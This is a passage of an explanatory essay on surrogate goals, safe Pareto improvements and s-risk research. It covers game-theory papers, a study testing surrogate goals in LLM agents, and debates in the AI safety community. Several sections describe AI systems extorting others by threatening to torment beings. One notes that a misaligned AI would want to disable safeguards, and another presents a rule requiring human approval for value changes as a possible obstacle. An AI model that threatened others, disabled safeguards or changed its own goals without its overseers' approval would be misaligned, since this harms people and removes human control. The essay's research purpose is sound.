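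The companion paper, *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019), considers Bob's uncertainty about how Alice would react to a threat. Everybody knows that people fear death, but Bob can only guess how she would react to a threat about platinum. If he cares only about the average result, the sphere needs to be just slightly better on average. If he is cautious and wants to avoid picking a target who won't give in, it has to be much better. In one of Baumann's examples, Bob's utility is 1 − 1/*x*, where *x* is how vulnerable the target is. If he knows exactly how vulnerable Alice is to death threats, but his estimate for the sphere could easily be off by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, the sphere has to be 2.7 times as good a target on average before he will use it. If his estimate could easily be off by a factor of seven, the sphere has to be about 44 times as good.

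Those figures would ruin Alice's bargaining position. Baumann expected an agent to have more influence over the typical estimate than over its uncertainty, so she could do little about them. A threatener who likes gambles would instead prefer the less certain target. Baumann did not know whether real threateners resemble his awkward cases, but a surrogate goal that Bob can inspect would reduce the uncertainty in all of them.

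### Safe Pareto improvements

Baumann's requirements all aim to keep the new situation as much like the old one as possible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) turned this idea into a mathematical definition. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this is certain no matter how the people or machines involved would have behaved without the change.

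In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to be cleverer than itself. A commission can demand the desert or yield, with or without an army. Each commission does better with an army whatever the other side does, so both will raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

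The parliaments can agree to instruct their commissions to leave the armies at home and to score conflicting unarmed demands as if they had led to war. Each pair in the table lists Aliceland's payoff first, then Bobbesia's.

| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions score it | Without armies, what the countries really get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
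| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The two columns the commissions face are identical, so a commission that would have demanded the desert with an army will demand it without one. The only difference is that war becomes a harmless stalemate. Neither parliament has to predict what its commission will do or agree with the other parliament about who deserves the desert.

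The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and would play the same way if it were removed. The second is that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer call both assumptions undemanding, and they are plausible for clever representatives with no other ties. The second could fail if the options' labels affect how the representatives play, as when one of two equally good meeting places is famous.

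If both commissions play the game's one symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, war breaks out one time in sixteen. Each country then expects 0.75 points with armies and 1 point without them. The deal is still safe even if the commissions play differently.

A parliament that disarmed on its own would invite an invasion, so each instruction has to apply only if the other side gives a matching one. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the players can reach any safe improvement this way in an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its instruction, as long as the default outcome would have given each at least what it can guarantee itself. They also studied improvements that need only one side to change its instructions, which are closer to Alice's sphere. In their example, two robots share a resource. One has an incentive to steal it, and the other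 guards it closely, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and have the robot score honest outcomes as though it had stolen and the other had stood guard. The other robot then does not need to guard the resource, and both owners do better.

Requiring an improvement to be safe rules out some good agreements. In another of their games, the players might do better on average if each were guaranteed 3 points, but this isn't a safe improvement because one possible outcome already gives one player 4. Safe improvements can also be very hard to find. Under the two assumptions, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case. It becomes easy if the players can invent new moves and attach any achievable results to them.

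Later work has widened the range of cases. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which avoids having to prove what a representative really wants. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) lets players settle a dispute with a "token game", whose moves are meaningless but whose result decides what they then do in reality. Its example is a version of Chicken in which each player can dare or swerve, and both get -9 points if both dare. With side payments, the players can replace every payoff *v* with half of *v* plus 2.5. The payoff for mutual daring then rises from -9 to -2, the payoff for swerving while the other dares rises from 1 to 3, and the best payoff stays at 5.

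The players have only rescaled the payoffs, so they have no reason to play differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that side payments, and surprisingly even a promise to destroy some of one's own winnings, make such deals possible in more games. If the players can also sell an outside investor a contract that depends on the token game's result, a deal exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods found improvements much more often than the earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger.

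### Would people become more reckless?

An improvement is safe only if both sides go on behaving as they would have without it. Kovarik doubted that they would, because the people who build and choose the AIs know that conflict has become less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites this objection in its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements.

Suppose Alice is an AI and her owner keeps the original values. While Bob threatens the sphere, an Alice who gives in nine times out of ten costs her owner 18 per threat, while one who never gives in costs nothing because the owner doesn't mind spheres. The owner therefore has a reason to replace her with a more stubborn model. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies that keep whichever AI loses the least money will gradually end up with stubborn ones. Bob then gets nothing from threatening spheres and may go back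 to threatening lives, and the stubborn AI will refuse those threats too.

Oesterheld replied that he knew of this problem and agreed it mattered. It would be bad, for example, if people spent twenty years training their AIs differently because they expected to use surrogate goals eventually. But he thought it was easy to find situations where the problem doesn't arise. An agent that changes its own goal today will make all its later decisions by the new goal, including how stubborn to be. Similarly, two parties to a single dispute could hire lawyers and pay them according to the altered payoffs. A client might beg the lawyer to hold out, but the lawyer would earn more by ignoring the plea. The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place, though Oesterheld doubted that clients could easily identify one.

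His reply is convincing for a single dispute and for an agent that adopts its surrogate goal early. It is weaker for AI companies, which release new models frequently and can measure accurately how stubborn each one is. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore treats timing as important. If the owner decides what an AI will demand before adding the surrogate goal, someone who loses nothing when threats are carried out will have set those demands.

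The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two conditions that an AI might have to meet before others would agree to a deal with it. "Participation independence" requires the AI to make the same demands whether or not the other side joins. "Foreknowledge independence" also requires those demands to be the same as if the AI had known from the start that the other side would not join. An AI that demands 60% of something from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no deal. The Center has not settled whether the second condition is necessary.

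Several safe improvements may be available, and the parties may disagree about which to use, which brings back the bargaining problem that the idea was meant to avoid. Oesterheld has also pointed out that although a safe improvement is certainly better than the default way of playing, this doesn't show that it is better than some third way.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses some of this with "renegotiation", in which agents bargain as they otherwise would and agree to a less harmful outcome only if the bargaining fails. In the Center's illustration, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They keep their demands but agree to fight without the device if the demands clash. Under certain assumptions about what agents believe about those who refuse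 such deals, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given the other side everything it demanded. The Center is now checking how far those assumptions hold when one agent commits before another.

The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, and mainly worries that people will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If the AI's overseers then died in a war, it could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center mentions two historical precedents, single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which warriors on the North American plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him.

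### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), reports the first test of surrogate goals in AI systems. The surrogate goal was to prevent other people from burning money. A threatener who would have spent $100 on negative advertisements about a business can instead threaten to burn $100, which costs the threatener the same and does the business no harm. The agent should give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it would have given in to the threat to run the advertisements.

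The researchers drafted 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In one version it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in another it threatens to burn its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 to bake pineapple pizzas. An agent that gave in to these pointless threats would have learned only to obey anyone who sounds threatening.

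Some models never gave in to any threat, which makes a surrogate goal trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspected that pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from, so a model assumes that anyone making a threat has a reason to expect it to work. To get a sensible starting point, they adjusted the instructions until responses varied and the models mostly ignored pointless threats. They then ran every scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in.

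They compared four methods, using models from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

- **Simple prompt:** the instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** one prompt asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat, another translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the translation.
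- **Three steps with a trained translator:** the same, with a model fine-tuned for the second step.

The three-step method runs each prompt separately, so the prompt for the decision doesn't include the surrogate threat or any mention of surrogate goals. Otherwise, the model might be less likely to give in, because the prompt would show that the user will come to no harm.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order held for all the models. The researchers measured the squared difference between the rates of giving in, where 0.001 corresponds to a gap of roughly three percentage points. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, with 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. Training it on its own answers to ordinary threats worked better than training it on GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 did poorly at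 the three-step method because it often refused to translate threats, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The methods differed most in their side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which an agent could stop money from burning although nobody was making a threat, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. Ideally the surrogate goal would not change the agent's behaviour in these scenarios, just as Alice should leave jewellers alone.

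| Method | Typical change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
| --- | --- |
| Three steps | 1 to 5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | a little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | about 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | more than 10% |

The three-step method does well because it sends any text without a surrogate threat straight to the ordinary model. Both this method and fine-tuning also had little or no effect on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some of these tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores held up. But the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse far more often on a separate set of statements used to ask the models about their attitudes. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend the three-step method overall.

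The three-step method also avoids Yudkowsky's objection, at least for now. The surrogate exists only in the program around the model, so the model never acquires a new goal that it might want to delete. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the related point in its agenda that an agent doesn't need new preferences if it is equally likely to give in to surrogate and ordinary threats of equal credibility and cost. However, the method protects only against threats that pass through the program, and an outsider has to be able to confirm that the program is running.

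The experiments did not test that kind of credibility. No threatener in them chose between targets, so they show that a model can treat two threats alike, but not whether this would draw threats away. The researchers deliberately made the agent care equally about the two, which gives a threatener no reason to prefer either. They suggest that an owner could also make the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but that would change how it treats a threatener who doesn't understand or notice the surrogate goal.

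The scenarios were also simple. The agent could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had one obvious counterpart. A real business could respond to a negative advertising campaign with positive advertisements, but it is not clear what the matching response to burning money would be. An ordinary threat may also draw in a third party who doesn't care whether anyone burns money, as in Baumann's problem of Alice's relatives. For cases like these, Oesterheld and colleagues propose measuring how much other agents extract from an AI with each kind of threat. That would test the whole arrangement, including whether threateners believe in it.

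## How the wider AI safety community received the proposals

Outside the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), people argued far more about whether astronomical suffering deserved special attention than about how to prevent it. In June 2017, a year after Gloor's report came out, Kaj Sotala shared Max Daniel's Boston talk on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers interested in AI risk. His post drew more than a hundred comments. FRI's *S-risks* (2017), the written version of the talk, introduces the idea to newcomers, and many LessWrong regulars turned out to be new to it.

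### Why the idea was news

One regular, cousin_it, called the talk the most important thing they had read on the site in a long time. They still thought s-risks much less likely than extinction, but no longer concluded from this that nobody needed to worry about them. They now pictured the possible superintelligences as a landscape, mostly a flat plain of paperclip maximisers and similar machines that simply kill everyone. A thin peak stands for AIs that get human values right, and the enormously deep pit around it stands for AIs that get them almost right. If people aiming for the peak were more likely to land in the pit, cousin_it would prefer the plain. This is the near-miss worry, which Yudkowsky turned into a design principle in the same year.

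Another regular, komponisto, thought people on the site had known about such risks all along, because MIRI's decision theory covers outcomes no matter how bad they are. Sotala disagreed, saying he had never seen anyone there conclude that extreme suffering was a distinct category that needed separate work.

David Althaus pointed out that his article with Gloor, which made much the same case, had appeared on LessWrong in October 2016, and he wondered whether it had failed to explain the idea. Some readers had seen earlier articles without realizing how bad s-risks could be. One of them said the catchy name had helped and complained that older essays had hidden the point behind technical terms. Gloor said that he and Althaus had deliberately kept their article balanced and avoided very strong claims. He was concerned that neither the article nor his report on fail-safe measures had got the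 point across. At this stage the proposals were overlooked more than rejected, since even readers who were alarmed by the problem in 2017 had taken little notice of the 2016 report on what to do about it.

The talk also put some people off. One reader gave up before reaching the definition of an s-risk, so Daniel added a paragraph at the top to fix this. Others objected to his remark that s-risks were roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. Tomasik explained that "severe" referred to how bad the experience was for each victim, not to the number of victims. One critic replied that he considered factory farming an efficient way to produce food, which was a disagreement about ethics rather than AI.

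### How much worse than extinction?

cousin_it had claimed that an s-risk could be more than a million times as bad as extinction without being a million times less likely. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction and that the available measures against them were perhaps ten times less effective. On those figures, work on s-risks is the better choice only if an s-risk is more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction. Christiano agreed that anyone who accepted the million should mainly worry about s-risks, but he didn't accept it.

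One of his reasons was that averaging over ratios is misleading. Suppose somebody gives even odds to two views, one on which a future full of suffering is a million times as bad as extinction and one on which the two are equally bad. If they set the badness of extinction at 1, the badness of the suffering averages about 500,000. If they instead set the badness of the suffering at 1, the badness of extinction averages about 0.5, which makes the suffering only twice as bad. The same beliefs support both figures, so giving some weight to a view that implies a ratio of a million isn't enough to justify that ratio.

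The other reason concerned how much good a future could contain. If pleasure can be as intense as pain for the same resources, the good lost through extinction could nearly equal the bad created by an s-risk, at least for someone who weighs the two equally. Christiano put the chance of that at more than a quarter. Carl Shulman suggested why pain looks so much easier to produce today. An animal that could give itself pleasure at will would stop looking for food and mates, so evolution limited pleasure through boredom, full stomachs and other checks. Animals don't try to hurt themselves, so pain didn't need similar limits. Engineers with full control of a digital mind could remove the limits on pleasure.

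cousin_it was not persuaded. They would strongly object to creating a box of pleasure together with a box of pain, and doubted that further reflection would change their mind. Minds redesigned to enjoy themselves as cheaply as they suffer might also be so alien that people would not want to give them the universe.

Christiano also questioned how suffering-focused thinkers choose which intuitions to trust. Most creatures prefer to go on living even at the risk of extreme pain. Someone who thinks life is on balance bad can dismiss that preference as a product of evolution, which would have instilled it whether or not life was worth living. But evolution also instilled our horror of intense pain, so the same argument would dismiss that horror too.

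Gloor did not defend the ratio of a million either. He thought s-risks should come first only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness, and that everyone else's priorities were less clear. He and Christiano therefore disagreed less about AI than the length of the thread suggests. For someone who gives little weight to happiness, extinction loses little of value, so the ratio can be arbitrarily large. The Center on Long-Term Risk now appeals to people who are unsure which moral view is right, arguing that preventing intense suffering is the top priority on some plausible views and important enough on many others to be a robust cause. Christiano thought that taking moral uncertainty seriously would push people away from extreme conclusions, including this one.

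### Doubts about the scenarios

Christiano also argued that even someone who cared only about suffering should worry only about *optimised* suffering, which an agent creates deliberately and efficiently. An AI that devoted resources to producing agony could produce vastly more of it than if it spent them on a factory whose workers happened to suffer. Of the scenarios in Daniel's talk, Christiano thought only conflict was at all likely to lead to optimised suffering. If he was right, most of Gloor's 2016 report addressed the wrong problem, because its measures against uncontrolled AI dealt with suffering that arises as a by-product. Gloor agreed that most of the suffering in cousin_it's pit would be accidental and fairly unoptimised, but still thought it would be extremely bad compared with anything that exists today.

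A reader called tristanm also doubted the remaining scenarios, arguing that an AI that can calculate directly what serves its goal may have no use for pain, and that a very rapid growth in intelligence would probably leave one winner with no rivals to fight. Sotala answered that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still have many competing states.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to the site, wanted people to keep civilisation going until they understood much more about ethics and decision theory, and then to build an AI that could work out what to do about suffering. He thought an AI good enough to colonise the universe could also stop astronomical suffering there, so work on preventing such suffering was not very different from other work on existential risk. He conceded that the community had perhaps grown large enough for some people to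 work on suffering separately.

Christiano thought this advice was sound for people unsure of their values, but not for people already committed to a suffering-focused view. He believed that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering, which gives others a reason to threaten them with it. Helping one more such civilisation survive could therefore increase suffering. Dai found it just as plausible that such civilisations would reduce total suffering. Baumann's proposal for surrogate goals, published a few months later, offers a way to avoid this problem, because a civilisation could go on hating suffering without inviting threats to create it.

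The commenters said little about how to build safer AI. cousin_it suggested that solving the problem of consciousness and telling an AI what suffering is might prevent the worst hells without a full account of human values. Gloor warned against ruling out suffering in simulations whatever the consequences. He thought allowing some of it early on might be the lesser evil if it made an AI easier to control.

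### What outsiders saw

A year after the talk, Sotala told the Future of Life Institute that "basically no one else seems to be looking at suffering risks". The interviewer, Lucas Perry, had made suffering risks the subject of the second episode of a new series on alignment. He also suggested that technologies tend to create suffering when people use them to optimise hard for something else, as with factory farming. Sotala thought a risk was worth working on only if it was severe enough, likely enough and possible to influence.

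An investor known as Larks wrote yearly reviews of AI safety research for the Effective Altruism Forum, comparing each organisation's output with its budget to help donors decide where to give. The 2017 review covered groups as small as AI Impacts, which had a budget of about $60,000, but not FRI.

In 2018 Larks gave FRI its own entry, with four papers. Larks thought that Sotala and Gloor had surveyed the possible routes to vast suffering well, but had concentrated too much on suffering when many other things could go wrong. Larks summarized Baumann's essay on surrogate goals fairly and raised one objection, that threateners would surely ignore a surrogate that was worse for them than the original target. The objection is correct if the agent can still be threatened through the original target, in which case the surrogate achieves nothing.

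Larks was much harsher about the ethics, calling negative utilitarianism "an absurd and potentially dangerous doctrine", but was somewhat reassured by FRI's research on why people should cooperate with those who have other values. The review ended with donation decisions in a simple cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds first. Larks wrote there that FRI had done some very interesting work but seemed to have enough money, and that risky unilateral action was more of a worry at FRI than at other organisations. Disagreement about values had therefore lost FRI some of Larks's trust, even though Larks liked several of the papers.

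In 2019 Larks called suffering-focused ethics "quite misguided" but considered FRI's approach to it thoughtful. FRI's staff had not led any paper directly relevant to alignment that year. The foundation that included FRI had spent about $1.1 million over the same year, so money was no longer the obvious constraint. However, Larks did not count blog posts, and most of the fail-safe ideas had appeared only on blogs and in reports.

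The Effective Altruism Foundation, one of the groups most worried about s-risks, used its *Donation Recommendations 2018* to advise donors who wanted to support a particular organisation to give to MIRI, rather than to a separate field of worst-case AI safety. It considered MIRI's mathematical work on the foundations of agency the approach to alignment most likely to produce safeguards against the very worst outcomes. It said donors willing to let others choose could do better by giving to its own fund. Larks, who had supported MIRI for years, stopped that year because MIRI had begun to keep most of its results secret.

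### Rules for writing about the future

In July 2019 the Open Philanthropy Project, which advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna on their giving, awarded the Effective Altruism Foundation $1 million. Around the same time, two sets of unpublished guidelines on how to write about the long-term future were circulating.

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, one of the two people who had investigated the grant, wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) for organisations in effective altruism that mostly wrote about preventing extinction. He asked writers to acknowledge that a future without extinction could still contain great suffering, and to state openly when an argument assumed that future lives would be good on average. He also asked them to mention ways of reducing astronomical harm, such as approaches to alignment "optimized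 for reducing harm", and put this request in bold because the foundation considered it especially important. The request applied only when the audience was receptive and the writer was comfortable with it and thought it might help. Nick Bostrom, Carl Shulman, MIRI and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours were among those who endorsed the document.

The foundation's managers, including Gloor and Althaus, wrote the companion guidelines for people with suffering-focused views. They recommended discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They feared that people who believed the future would contain more bad than good, and who also held certain other beliefs, would be especially likely to do harm. They asked writers who insisted on discussing such questions to include some of the best arguments against their own position.

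This looks like the kind of bargain Tomasik recommended in 2011. The larger community would pay more attention to s-risks, and the smaller one would say less about pessimism. The proposals benefited because practical measures were the only subject that both documents encouraged people to discuss.

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who had worked at FRI, accused the people behind the guidelines of suppressing ideas and called for outside scrutiny (Knutsson 2019). He had just had a paper accepted that challenges the moral views Beckstead favoured. Stefan Torges, who helped run the foundation, asked him whether he had considered changing the paper's title or abstract, and Knutsson refused. He also reported hearing that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines, and that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if the foundation had not written its own guidelines. He asked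 to be removed from FRI's website.

Knutsson asked both organisations direct questions, including whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. Open Philanthropy answered that it had nothing to add to the public page about the grant, and Torges declined to answer. Knutsson did not accuse Torges or FRI of malice, and he acknowledged that he lacked conclusive evidence for everything he raised.

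The documents support part of Knutsson's complaint, since they show that experienced writers on one side of a moral dispute privately asked others to leave out one of its central claims. The evidence linking this request to the money consists of the timing, Beckstead's involvement in both and Knutsson's account of a conversation. Beckstead's guidelines also told writers to put truth ahead of cooperation if the two conflicted, and not to voice support for proposals they found unpromising. Whatever the motive for the guidelines, their existence means that if writers with suffering-focused views said less about their pessimism after 2019, or if others mentioned s-risks more politely, neither change is good evidence that the two sides had come to agree about ethics.

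### From safeguards to bargaining

The strongest doubts about feasibility came from inside the group. Shah had doubted that the narrower problem was easier than alignment, but Gloor went further in his comment under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, where he gave up most of his 2016 ideas in favour of bargaining research. He also asked anyone who understood the leading alignment approaches to get in touch, because somebody still had to work out which of them would reduce s-risks.

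In 2019 FRI's Jesse Clifton published a research agenda for the new direction, on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Conflict between AIs could cause severe suffering even if none of them has the goals its makers intended. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another, whose goals are close to what its makers intended, wants as many human-like creatures as possible. The first has no interest in suffering, but it can try to win planets by threatening to torment the second one's creatures. If the second refuses, the first may carry out the threat to protect its reputation. The resulting suffering could be far worse than anything the two would cause if they divided the planets peacefully.

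Two AIs that both want paperclips would threaten each other's paperclips rather than beings that can suffer. A war between them might still involve suffering minds, such as programs that design weapons. Preventing conflict is therefore most valuable if at least one side cares about beings that can suffer, as systems trained on human writing may.

A misaligned AI has a reason to disable most of Baumann's safeguards, but no reason to remove its ability to reach settlements, since war harms both sides. Developers who failed completely at alignment could therefore still produce an AI that prefers settling to fighting. However, the same ability could make an AI better at extortion, so the choice of which bargaining skills and commitments to encourage matters a great deal.

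Christiano had considered a related idea in 2017, making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, and judged it the best available measure against s-risks. He still ranked it well below alignment because it was much less urgent. People with an aligned AI could deal with extortion later, with the AI's help. He made an exception for the case in which alignment fails, which FRI had been preparing for since 2013.

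### The appeal of 2023

In 2023 Gloor expanded his earlier request for technical help into a long appeal to alignment researchers on the Effective Altruism Forum. He acknowledged that people had begun working on s-risks because these would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, and only then looked for ways they could happen. Anyone who picks the worst-looking risks from many uncertain estimates will tend to pick overestimates, and people who search for reasons why something might happen usually find some. There was also no reason to expect the people who cared most about s-risks to be the best at preventing them. Gloor thought the most promising measures required knowledge of how developers design and train advanced AI, which his colleagues had not specialised in.

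Sotala left MIRI when it moved towards mathematical research, which was not his strength. FRI later contacted him because it had noticed his writing.

Gloor also admitted that reducing s-risks seemed to require forecasts of a world already transformed by AI, one step further than most forecasting about AI has to go. His answer was that agents preserve their goals. Nobody can predict what an AI will encounter in a thousand years, but if it keeps the goals and ways of making decisions that it has at the start, people who influence those will influence what it does much later. He suggested several aims for such work:

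- keep AI designs well away from those that would produce fates worse than death, as Yudkowsky had proposed
- train early systems to think only about the short term, or at least not to model distant superintelligences
- avoid creating powerful, goal-directed AIs that have little to lose, especially ones that care nothing for human values
- prevent traits like malevolence from emerging in training
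- if several powerful AIs emerge, make them similar enough to coordinate well.

These are easier to connect to actual systems than most items on the 2016 list, and Stastny's Plan B experiments are one attempt to do so. But the argument about lasting goals assumes that an AI keeps the goals it starts with, and that developers can influence those goals after failing to align it.

As in 2016, Gloor did not think people needed to settle whether alignment work increased or reduced s-risks overall. He thought the effect of extra alignment work was hard to determine and probably small compared with that of measures aimed directly at s-risks. He therefore proposed that the community fund a mix of work that would advance alignment and, on balance, reduce s-risks.

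Gloor also offered people with other values a reason to help that did not require them to change their ethics. He argued that just as parents who want many children have a duty to take reasonable precautions against their children being predictably miserable, people who want to fill the future with happy beings have a duty to guard against accidentally filling it with unhappy ones. This fits Christiano's position better than a claim that s-risks are a million times as bad as extinction, since it requires only reasonable precautions. Gloor did not claim that such precautions were available yet, and said it might still be too early to know what the relevant AI systems would look like. He asked researchers at least to keep watch and not assume that the s-risk community "has got it all covered".

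Since then, some writers on s-risks have stopped focusing on particular scenarios. They argue that the worst outcomes probably require several dangers at once, such as conflict between AIs that also have malevolent traits, and that these dangers make each other much worse. If so, keeping many dangers at moderate levels may be better than trying to eliminate one.

Even the shift towards bargaining research has critics among people who take s-risks seriously. Under the forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, one commenter said that s-risk work in practice meant writing papers and open-source simulations based on game theory. Another replied that such research could be useful but also very dangerous, and that nobody should publish it on their own initiative. The first commenter largely agreed, and wondered whether even unpublished work might end up in an AI's training data. They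 thought the work could help that AI avoid a disastrous conflict, but might not help, or might even do harm, if the other AIs it dealt with had never encountered it.
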